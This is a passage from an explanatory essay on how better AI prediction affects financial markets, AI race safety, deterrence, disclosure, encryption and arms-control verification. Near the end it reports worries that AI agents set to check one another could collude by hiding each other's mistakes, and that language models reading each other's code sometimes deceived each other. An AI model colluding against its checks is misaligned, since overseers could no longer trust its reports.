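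That result assumes that information does not also become cheaper for the dealer. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models a market where everyone sees the same public records but some investors have better AI for analysing them. Each investor also has a private clue, such as what they learned by visiting a supplier. An investor whose AI has already inferred strong sales from public records learns less from the visit, and so trades less on it. In one of the paper's calculations, the precision with which prices reveal private news falls by about 16 percent after better AI arrives and investors retrain their systems.

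However, the same trades put the AI's analysis into the price, where other people can use it. In another calculation, the spread of advanced AI makes prices about 36 percent more informative to an investor with basic tools. For an investor with the best tools, prices add about 13 percent less information to what they can work out themselves. The benefit of upgrading to better AI falls by more than half as rivals adopt it, which should limit how many investors pay for it.

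Evidence from real markets is consistent with this but weak. Shimao forecast companies' earnings from historical US data and found that adding current market information reduced a simple model's error by 0.60 percent and a richer model's by 0.14 percent. The improvements are small, and the test doesn't show that AI trading changed the information in prices.

### AI traders in 2026

Ordinary AI models, which failed to beat market prices in forecasting tests, have also tended to lose money when they trade. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a US prediction market, from January to March. Each model lost between 16 and 31 percent. On Polymarket, where the models could choose any available market and traded for about a month, they lost only 1.1 percent on average. Models that did more research did no better. All six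 models are now outdated and had only basic tools, so the test is weak evidence about specialized systems.

The evidence of large profits comes mainly from company founders. Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten that one founder told him his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25 percent with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose or fell. Alexander believes them, though he says the second result could be luck. Founders have an incentive to report large profits, and those whose systems lost money are less likely to report their results.

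The first founder also said he couldn't repeat his success, because his AI had already taken the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. This is what one would expect from Grossman and Stiglitz, and it suggests that such a trading advantage may be short-lived.

Casual traders have kept trading despite their losses. Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) argues that most of them compete against professionals. More than half of Polymarket accounts lost money on the US midterm elections, according to an analysis reported in CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. Yet trading on prediction markets reached $19.46 billion in one week in September, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026). These figures don't show how much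 of the lost money went to AI systems.

In these markets the dealers may be the better-informed side. Davis-Diver (2026) reports in *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi* that Kalshi recruits hedge funds and quantitative trading firms to post prices. Such firms face less risk from better-informed customers than the dealer in the example did, so the market can stay open while casual traders lose steadily. People who bet for fun may tolerate these losses for longer than a company that trades to reduce its risks.

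### Loans that work because nobody checks

Investors study companies before buying their shares, but in short-term lending both sides may do better if nobody investigates. *Understanding the role of debt in the financial system* (Holmström, 2015) explains this with a pawnshop. If someone pawns a watch for $200, the broker only has to be confident that it would sell for more than that. The owner can buy it back for a fixed sum, so the two don't need to agree on whether it is worth $400 or $600.

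*Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises* (Dang, Gorton and Holmström, 2020) extends this idea to loans between financial firms. It shows that debt gives traders less reason to investigate than any other contract, because debt pays a fixed amount unless the *collateral*, the asset that secures the loan, is worth less than the debt. This lets people use short-term debt almost like money.

Suppose a bank needs cash today and promises to pay back 100, with a bundle of mortgages as collateral. The mortgages have a 99 percent chance of being worth 150 and a 1 percent chance of being worth 50, so the promise is worth 99.5 on average. Investigating the mortgages would save the lender from overpaying by 49.5 one time in 100, or about 0.5 on average. If investigating costs 1, it isn't worthwhile. The lender pays 99.5, and neither side knows more than the other.

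Then public news raises the chance of bad mortgages to 10 percent. The promise is still worth 95, but investigating it would now save the lender 4.5 on average. To keep the lender from investigating, the bank must borrow no more than 60, because investigating then saves only 0.1 × (60 − 50) = 1. A drop of less than 5 percent in the promise's value has cut the loan by about 40 percent. The bank could instead let the lender investigate, but one time in ten the lender would find bad mortgages and might refuse to lend. If the bank has to repay its own depositors that day, it might not survive either the smaller loan or the refusal.

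### The evidence from 2007 and 2008

Holmström thinks the financial crisis began this way. Until June 2007, highly rated slices of risky US home loans traded close to the prices a statistical model predicted. Then two funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, and similar slices began trading at widely different prices. Contracts tied to the top-rated slices, which had traded near full value, also fell, and they fell further in August after trouble at funds run by BNP Paribas. Lenders then pulled out of a large market for short-term debt secured by loans, and sales of new loan-backed securities dropped sharply.

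Scattered prices show that traders no longer agreed, but don't establish that they had begun investigating. Holmström himself says that forced sales and links between banks make the causes hard to separate once a run has begun. *The Information View of Financial Crises* (2020), a review by Dang, Gorton and Holmström, more specifically predicts that after a shock lenders will reduce loans or demand more collateral, not just charge more interest.

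The economist Ernst-Ludwig von Thadden offers another explanation in a comment published with Holmström's paper. A loan at 5 percent interest is 20 times as large as a year's interest on it, and short-term lenders can demand the whole loan back each time it comes due. Shareholders can't ask the company to return their investment. A run could therefore start for reasons unrelated to information. The two explanations are compatible, but if von Thadden's matters more, easier investigation would have less effect on the risk of a crisis.

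The main objection to leaving collateral unexamined is that hidden risks can build up. *Collateral Crises* (Gorton and Ordoñez, 2014) models an economy in which firms with poor collateral can borrow because nobody checks it. Lending and output grow, but information about borrowers goes out of date, until a small shock makes everyone want to investigate at once. In the model, a planner acting for society would produce more information than private lenders do, though not always enough to remove the danger. Holmström accepts much of this and says that the features that make short-term debt easy to trade in good times also make the rare crisis worse.

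### If checking becomes cheap

Dang and colleagues write that an infinite cost of investigation would be ideal for this kind of lending, but AI is likely to lower that cost. If investigating the bank's mortgages cost 0.1 instead of 1, the bank could borrow only 60 without tempting the lender to check, even with no bad news, which is the same limit the bad news imposed before.

But cheap checking in quiet times needn't cause a crisis. The bank could let the lender investigate, since only one bundle of mortgages in 100 is bad. Regular checks would also stop bad collateral from building up unnoticed. If everyone could see the results, banks with good mortgages could borrow 100 and the others 50, and no lender would have to fear a better-informed one. Banks would, however, lose their protection against turning out to have bad mortgages, which is the Hirshleifer effect again. It would be more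 dangerous if a few lenders secretly or suddenly gained the ability to check, because the others would then have reason to suspect any debt those lenders were willing to sell.

Holmström observed in 2015 that information technology was already making collateral cheaper to monitor, and thought this might shift lending towards more transparent debt. He still expected opaque debt to last, because markets that need a lot of information are expensive to run. AI may weaken that reason by lowering those costs.

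## Is a technology race safer when rivals know each other's progress?

In an early model of AI development, rivals in a race take more care when they know less about one another's abilities, and even about their own. Similarly, a bank and its lender may both do better if nobody examines the collateral. Later work on technology races suggests that knowing less makes rivals more careful in some races but not in others.

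### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

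A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. When *e* is 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

A race between two teams with an enmity of 1 has the same structure as Anna and Ben's first-price auction. Capability corresponds to the value of the painting, the score to the bid, and safety to the profit the winner keeps. A team that knows only its own capability gives up half of it for safety, just as Anna bid half of what the painting was worth to her. If both capabilities are public, the weaker team drops all precautions, and the stronger one can take only as many as its lead allows.

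| Capabilities of the two teams | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own | Chance of disaster if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 55% | 90% |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 55% | 30% |

The stronger team wins in every case. When it knows only its own capability, which is 0.9, it chooses a safety level of 0.45 whatever the rival's capability. It cuts safety to 0.1 if it learns that the rival is close behind and raises it to 0.7 if it learns that the rival is far behind.

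Publicity does harm in close races and good in uneven ones, so its overall effect depends on how widely capabilities vary. The next table shows averages over all possible pairs, again with an enmity of 1.

| Range of capabilities | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

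In the first row, the good and bad effects of publicity cancel exactly. They no longer cancel when leads can exceed 1, because a team that is already completely safe can't become safer with a bigger lead.

Teams that don't even know their own capability are the most careful. If capability ranges from 0 to 2, cutting safety by 0.1 would raise a team's chance of winning by at most 5 percentage points. It would also add a 10 percent risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so the cut isn't worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take the risk, because it would probably lose otherwise.

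Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information increases the danger, but their formulas include exceptions. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 56 percent when capabilities are private and 42 percent when they are public. The weaker team minds losing less than it would at higher enmity, so it competes less fiercely, and the stronger team can maintain a safety level of twice its lead.

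### When a small lead isn't decisive

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalize the model to two states and let the one with the lower score sometimes win. A state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × its lead)),

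where its lead is its own score minus its rival's, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning when *m* is 5, 73 percent when *m* is 10 and 99 percent when *m* is 50.

They compare the same three cases, in which capabilities are unknown, private or public. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. The unknown case is always at least as safe as the private one. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are highly decisive. In their plotted example, with an enmity of 0.9, the private case is riskier when *m* is below 6 and the public case is riskier when *m* is above 6.

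Their explanation is that when capabilities are public, the danger comes mainly from rivals who know they are close. Each will give up a lot of safety for a tiny advantage if that advantage decides the race, but this temptation fades quickly as luck becomes more important. When capabilities are private, the danger comes mainly from weak states, which give up safety because they expect to be behind. They have almost as much reason to do so when luck matters a little more.

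For the two pairs in the first table, the public case works out as follows.

| Capabilities, known to both | Chance of disaster when any lead wins | When *m* is 10 | When *m* is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 90% | 79% | 59% |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 30% | 43% | 37% |

The close race becomes much safer as luck matters more. The uneven race becomes more dangerous at first, because the weaker state now has a chance of winning. When *m* is 10, that state chooses a safety level of only 0.12 and wins about 15 percent of the time.

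The exact point at which private information becomes riskier than public information is doubtful. If the range of possible capabilities shrinks to almost nothing, there is nothing to reveal, so both cases should lead to the same safety level. But with an enmity of 1 and *m* at 5, the paper's formulas give safety levels of 0.40 for the public case and 0.28 for the private one. The private formula therefore seems to exaggerate the danger when small leads are only moderately decisive. The claim that public information sometimes makes a race safer doesn't depend on that formula, since it also holds in the older model when enmity is low.

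A better predictor could also change *m*. Emery-Xu and colleagues link decisiveness to how well researchers understand what remains to be done. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. It spent heavily to build one quickly and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. An AI system that could forecast which line of research would work might therefore make a race more dangerous without revealing anything about the rival.

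### Does falling behind make people relax?

The Cold War missile race shows what can happen when a state wrongly believes it is behind. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible information about Soviet missiles might have prevented this race. The example is some evidence for this, but limited, because they chose it to illustrate their model and because building more missiles is not the same as building them less safely.

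*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested the question with people in a repeated race. Unsafe choices brought higher immediate payoffs and faster progress, but they raised a participant's own risk of a setback if that participant won or tied. Falling behind led people to take more risks. This is evidence against the idea that a visible gap will calm a race, at least if the one behind still has a chance of winning. An important difference from the models is that a setback in the experiment hurt only the person who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in the models hurts everyone.

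### Seeing what a rival is doing now

In both race models, each side chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the other does. If rivals can respond, they can also use their knowledge of each other's progress to enforce restraint.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would do this without a government forcing them. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible that would end both firms' profits. The firms can agree to *pace*, which means developing only as fast as safety research allows. If either firm breaks the agreement, the other starts racing too.

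As with secret discounts in a cartel, the threat works only if the other firm discovers cheating soon enough. A firm that keeps new models secret for a while before releasing them can build a lead that lasts even after the other firm starts racing.

The more dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research, the longer firms can keep their models secret and still pace their development to that research. Suppose a year of full-speed work raises a firm's own profits by about 65 percent and lowers its rival's by about 26 percent, safety research moves half as fast as full-speed development, and firms discount future profits at 25 percent a year. If being ahead of safety research brings a constant 12 percent annual rate of disaster, pacing is possible only if firms keep their models secret for less than about 11 months. At 20 percent, the limit is nearly six years. At 25 percent or more, pacing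 is possible however long the models stay secret, and below 10 percent, the firms race however open they are.

This model weighs strongly against the finding that publicity is dangerous. The earlier models examine how learning a rival's ability changes a single decision, while this one examines whether a rival can cheat without consequences. Real AI companies can see at least some of each other's progress and respond to it, so this model seems closer to their situation.

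Transparency doesn't always help, even when rivals can respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a firm that stops developing can't start again, and its rival learns that it has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is long, both firms may keep racing until disaster strikes. A shorter delay can remove that danger, but a firm may then prefer to wait until it sees that its rival has stopped. When firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, better monitoring can therefore destroy an agreement to stop early, though still better monitoring restores it.

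### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

States might also attack because of what they learn about a rival's progress. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) could dominate all the others. Its rivals would therefore threaten to disable the project before it succeeded. The rivals might begin with cyberattacks and go as far as missile strikes on data centres. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help.

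Unlike most of the arrangements discussed so far, which depend on some secrets staying hidden, this one requires rivals to learn some of each other's secrets. A state that knows too little about its rival may miss a real threat or attack an imaginary one, as with preventive attacks on suspected weapons programmes.

Suppose one in five large AI projects is a real bid for dominance. Suppose also that attacking a project, including any retaliation, is a tenth as bad for a rival state as letting a real bid succeed. The state should then attack whenever it thinks the chance of a real bid is above 10 percent. Without further information, it attacks every project, and four attacks in five are mistakes. Intelligence reports that are right 60 percent of the time don't change this, because the chance is still 14 percent after a reassuring report. A reassuring report prevents an attack only if reports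 are right more than about 69 percent of the time. Out of 100 projects, a state with 90 percent accurate reports mistakenly attacks 8 and misses 2 real bids.

Poor visibility also weakens deterrence itself. A rival that expects an attack whatever it does gains nothing by holding back.

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could track each other's AI projects well enough for deterrence to work. He argues that chips and data centres are the easiest things to count but may be poor guides to progress. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that owed much of its success to better algorithms. A breakthrough might come too fast for a rival to detect it and respond, and the work may be spread over many laboratories, making it harder to monitor. Spying is also risky,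 since a spy who can monitor a project may be able to steal from it. Arnold worries that a government unsure whether its rival is close to superintelligence would think it safer to attack first.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, with or without their proposal. They say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to act. States could start with minor sabotage and explain what would make them escalate, so that an early mistake need not start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept inspections, which would make rivals' progress more visible.

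Abandoning the proposal would not make rival projects easier to see, but that doesn't show that threatening sabotage would make mistakes less likely. Starting with minor attacks helps only if the evidence improves before a state feels it must move on to serious ones. If a recursion took weeks, the evidence might not improve in time.

The two sides also disagree about whether the trigger is clear enough. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, notes that nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, a nuclear attack, whereas AI research could become automated gradually, without any single event to respond to. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter. They point out that nobody has yet tested how the United States would respond to a cyberattack that took down its power grid.

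In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney attributes part of the difficulty to forecasting. China could probably learn a good deal about current American AI systems by spying, but it would have more trouble predicting what a far more powerful one would let the United States do. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power at about 70 percent. If it did, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it would carry out serious sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates imply about a one-in-four chance that such threats would delay AI by at least six months. They are personal estimates, but they show how uncertain the deterrence proposal is even to someone who finds much of its logic convincing.

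Delaney also points out that anyone who wants this kind of deterrence to work has a reason to oppose the strongest security for AI laboratories, because rivals need to see the laboratories' progress. But weaker security would also let rivals steal the models.

Better surveillance could even make the threat of sabotage more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI might help states catch saboteurs and protect their projects from cyberattacks. Rivals might then have only missile strikes left to threaten. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes making a country's AI industry resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A state that expected to withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack on uncertain evidence.

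## What could replace arrangements that depend on secrecy?

Most of the remedies so far, such as decoys for missiles, second-price auctions for bids and compulsory pools for insurance, suit only one arrangement each. More general replacements let people choose which information to reveal, encrypt it, reveal it only under certain conditions, or bind themselves through code, treaties or laws. Each of these must still work when somebody can infer the secret from other data.

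### A right to stay silent

The simplest replacement is to let people keep facts about themselves private. Suppose job applicants are of four equally common kinds, whose work is worth $20, $30, $40 and $50 an hour. Each has taken a test that measures this exactly, and the law lets each decide whether to show employers the result. Employers compete for workers, so they pay each applicant what they expect the work to be worth.

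If nobody shows a result, everyone earns $35, so a $50 worker can gain $15 by showing hers. Once all the $50 workers do, the remaining applicants are worth only $30 on average. The $40 workers then have a reason to show theirs, and so on.

| Workers who stay silent | Pay for a silent applicant | What the best silent worker would gain by revealing |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | $35 | $15 |
| $20, $30 and $40 | $30 | $10 |
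| $20 and $30 | $25 | $5 |
| $20 only | $20 | Nothing |

Eventually only the worst applicants stay silent, so their silence identifies them and the right to privacy protects nobody. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981, and economists call the process *unravelling*.

Unravelling can stop early if revealing a result also harms the applicant, perhaps because the same record mentions an old illness. If the harm is equivalent to losing $6 an hour, a worker worth $30 an hour is worse off revealing her result as long as silent applicants earn $25. But if employers assume that every silent applicant is worth only $20, she is better off revealing it, and the employers' assumption is correct. Both outcomes are equilibria. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) gives a general condition, under which complete unravelling is possible in this example only if the harm is equivalent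 to losing no more than $10 an hour.

Employers may also doubt that a silent applicant has anything to reveal. Suppose half the applicants never took the test and can't prove it. Employers can't tell them from applicants who are withholding a result, so in equilibrium they pay every silent applicant $31.67. Workers with $20 and $30 results therefore earn more by staying silent. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds the same pattern in several earlier models, where unravelling fails because people can't prove that they have no evidence.

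The argument also assumes that the best types gain when others recognize them. If a shopper proves to a monopoly seller that she would pay at most $10, the seller will charge her $10, so she gains nothing from the proof. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies settings like this and finds that in some equilibria people are worse off than if they had no evidence to show.

Better inference weakens all these protections. An employer that can work out who took the test no longer has to allow for the possibility that a silent applicant never took it. An employer that can estimate the result from an applicant's writing or work history doesn't need to see it. Applicants who reveal their results make such estimates easier, because a model can learn from them what usually accompanies a good or bad result.

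### Sealing the message

Encryption offers stronger protection than a right to silence, at least for the message itself. Suppose Anna wants to bid $400,000 for the painting without letting Ben or the seller see the figure before the deadline. She can use a *cryptographic commitment*:

1. She picks a random number far too long for anyone to guess.
2. She puts the bid and the random number through a *hash function*, a public calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the fingerprint, or to find two texts with the same one.
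3. She publishes the fingerprint before the deadline.
4. After the deadline she publishes the bid and the random number, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check them.

Anna can't change her bid after step 3, and nobody can read it before step 4. Without the random number, Ben could calculate the fingerprint of every whole-dollar bid up to $1 million and look for a match. The scheme can't force Anna to open a bid she regrets, so the seller should also take a deposit.

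Opening all the bids shows everyone what the losers offered. *Secure multiparty computation* avoids this by letting several computers calculate a result from numbers that none of them can see. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, describes its first large practical use, an auction of Danish sugar beet contracts on 14 January 2008.

Danish farmers sold their beets to Danisco, the only processor in the country, and wanted to trade their delivery contracts with one another at auction. They were reluctant to let Danisco run the auction, because their bids would show how productive they were and Danisco could use that when renegotiating prices. So Danisco, the growers' association and a research project ran the auction together on three computers.

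A simplified example shows how the computers added up bids they couldn't read. Suppose one farmer wants to buy 20 tons at a certain price and another wants 50. The first farmer's computer picks a random slope, say 7, and draws the line 20 + 7*x*. It sends 27, 34 and 41, the line's heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, to three separate servers. The second farmer's computer picks a slope of −3 and sends them 47, 44 and 41. Each server adds its two numbers, which gives 74, 78 and 82. These sums lie on the line 70 + 4*x*, whose height at *x* = 0 is the total demand, 70 tons. The real system kept only the remainders after dividing by a very large prime number, so one server's share revealed nothing about a bid.

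The servers then compared total supply with total demand at the middle of 4,000 possible prices, moved to the half that had to contain the price where the two matched, and repeated this about 12 times. They revealed that price and how much each farmer would trade at it, but kept nearly everything else in the bids hidden. The auction had 1,229 bidders and transferred about 25,000 tons of production rights.

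The method relied on the three operators following the procedure, since any two could have combined their shares and read the bids. Such a system also cannot check whether a secret input is true. This hardly matters in an auction, where a bid binds the bidder, but it would matter if states entered their own missile counts.

Neither method protects a bid that a rival can guess. Ben could guess Anna's bid if he knew her habits and what the painting was worth to her, so she would also need a random device or a second-price rule. Danisco, which kept track of every farmer's quota, might similarly have estimated what the contracts were worth to each farmer.

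Encryption helps indirectly, because a rival who never sees Anna's losing bids has less data to learn her habits from. But it could help a cartel just as much. The graphite makers used a crude form of secure computation when each firm secretly typed its sales figures into their calculator, which added them up.

### Disclosure with conditions

Sometimes both sides would gain if one of them could safely prove something it keeps secret. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which two countries dispute a territory and one can't prove its strength without exposing a weakness.

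Suppose the territory is worth 1 and each country would lose 0.1 by fighting. After that loss, Country B would get 0.6 from a war if its army is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Country A thinks B is probably weak, so it offers 0.2, and a strong B fights. If inspectors could confirm B's strength, A would agree to give it 0.7 and keep 0.3, which is better for both than war. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in B's defences. If A then attacked that point, B would lose 0.15 and end up with 0.55, which is less than the 0.6 it would get from war now, so it refuses the inspection and fights. Unravelling fails here even though B could prove everything and lose nothing from the inspection itself.

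DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by letting each side make a commitment that depends on the other's. B commits to admit inspectors only if A has committed to offer 0.7 to a strong B and to leave the weak point alone. If A's commitment lacks either part, B reveals nothing and refuses to settle. A therefore can't get the information before deciding how to use it.

They prove that such commitments can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what they could expect if the others punished them. These outcomes include efficient ones that people can't reach in bargaining problems like Myerson and Satterthwaite's when they can only report their own valuations. Many wasteful outcomes meet the condition too, so the two sides still have to agree on a good one.

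The approach needs evidence that nobody can fake and commitments that each side can read and neither can break. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that today's institutions and AI systems are not transparent enough, and cannot bind themselves well enough, to meet these requirements. In ordinary inspection agreements, governments promise not to misuse what inspectors see, but they can break that promise after the inspectors go home.

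Now suppose A gets a predictor that finds the weak point without an inspection. B will lose 0.15 whether or not it admits inspectors, so it might as well let them in and avoid the war. In this example, better inference prevents the war but leaves B with 0.55, less than the 0.6 it got from fighting when the weak point was secret. B could still refuse to make peace unless A promised to leave the weak point alone, but it could no longer offer information in return.

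### Programs that read each other

If the players are computer programs, their commitments can be part of their code. In the standard example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect.

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it acts. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 3 each. If one player submits anything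 else, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

CliqueBot is fragile because it defects against a program that behaves identically but has one extra line of code. Later programs avoid this by examining the other program's behaviour. DupocBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. Two DupocBots cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. If a short enough proof existed that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that because the previous sentence can be proved, so can the claim that both cooperate.

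Another program, described in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 5 percent. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after about 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, so all the others do too. A player who always defects against this program gets an average of 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.20, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

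Unlike the earlier replacements, this one works better when the players can predict each other. Suppose Ben's program copies the move it predicts Anna's program will make, and its prediction is right with probability *q*. Anna gets 3*q* on average by cooperating and 5 − 4*q* by defecting, so she should cooperate if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only partial information about each other, and they also find in experiments that more transparency leads to more cooperation.

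But cooperation between programs may harm everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly that AI agents that developers assign to check one another's work could cooperate by hiding each other's mistakes. Bidding programs that could read one another's code could also agree to keep their bids low.

The main practical difficulty is proving that a player will run the code it shows. Sharing code can also expose secrets, such as the worst terms the player would accept. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code for a strategy from the private data it uses, or letting copies of two AI agents inspect each other inside a secure box that erases itself if a copy tries to pass on a forbidden secret.

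Neural networks' commitments are even harder to understand, because they may be stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately developed systems could understand each other's commitments unless their developers cooperated. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language models that could read each other's programs sometimes cooperated and sometimes deceived each other.

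### Transparency by treaty

Governments have long tried to replace secrecy about some of their weapons with agreed inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle is monitoring, which must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying but not so much that it endangers the state. In the earlier example of 100 mobile launchers, inspections that raised an attacker's chance of destroying each launcher from 95 to 99 percent would raise its chance of destroying them all from 0.6 to 37 percent.

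Until recently, the United States and Russia managed this balance through the New START treaty, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. According to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START treaty*, each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, and they exchanged about 2,000 notifications a year about their forces. They also promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites.

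Inspections under New START stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia still notify each other of some missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. In interviews for CFR's *Nukes Without Limits*, former officials said they expected intelligence estimates of Russian forces to become less precise, which may lead commanders to ask for more weapons. The treaty's promise not to interfere with the other side's monitoring satellites has also ended, which is dangerous because a state whose warning satellite suddenly stops working might suspect an attack.

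The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing the risks.

*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes an interim agreement monitored by satellite. Each side would open its silo doors as the other's satellites passed over, paint identifying codes on bombers and mobile launchers, and sometimes uncover the warheads on its missiles. AI would help identify and count bombers in the images. Satellites couldn't tell a real warhead from a dummy, but they could establish the maximum number of real ones. The United States and the Soviet Union followed the limits in the SALT II treaty until 1986 without on-site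 inspections, although the US Senate never ratified the treaty.

States could also prove their restraint unilaterally, as UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) suggests, using open data and widely available monitoring tools. Under the unravelling argument, silence would start to look suspicious if proof were easy and safe. But governments often have an innocent reason to stay silent, because the same evidence may help an attacker.

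Better inference makes treaties easier to verify but also more dangerous to join. AI that finds hidden factories in satellite images would make cheating harder. But an attacker could also use the codes that identify individual mobile launchers to learn each one's routine and predict where it would go in a crisis. Counting submarines in port is safer because it doesn't show where they will patrol. An agreement should reveal totals and keep movements secret, though it may become harder to reveal totals without also revealing movements.

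### Laws against predicting

A law can forbid prediction even when the data are public. In France, Article 33 of the March 2019 justice reform law prohibits anyone from using the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their jobs. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. Anyone can still read the published decisions and study how courts rule in general.

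The ban can stop companies from selling rankings of judges, because those companies have to advertise to find customers. It is much less likely to stop a law firm from privately making the same predictions to decide which cases to settle. If honest firms obey and a few others don't, only the firms that break the law will have predictions that everyone could otherwise have bought, which may be worse for their opponents.

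A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. This lets customers shop elsewhere or hide their data, but it doesn't stop the business from inferring what they will pay. A California law in force since January 2026 restricts pricing algorithms that competitors share, and New York has also banned landlords from using software that coordinates their rents. Both of these measures target collusion, so they would do little about a firm that predicted its rivals' prices by itself.

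Regulators can enforce such rules most easily when a company makes many similar decisions. They could send a shop two test customers who differ only in their browsing history and compare the prices each is offered. They could also compare an insurer's premiums across thousands of customers to see whether it was using forbidden data. A secret predictor would be hard to detect from a single bid, settlement or military attack, because there are no similar decisions to compare it with.

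### Who has to agree

An auction house can require cryptographic commitments without asking the bidders. The Danish auction needed the consent of Danisco and the growers, and both wanted a national market. Conditional disclosure and program equilibrium work only if every player adopts compatible technology, and a treaty works only if every important rival signs. Only one legislature has to pass a national law, but the law can't bind a foreign company or army that makes the forbidden prediction abroad.

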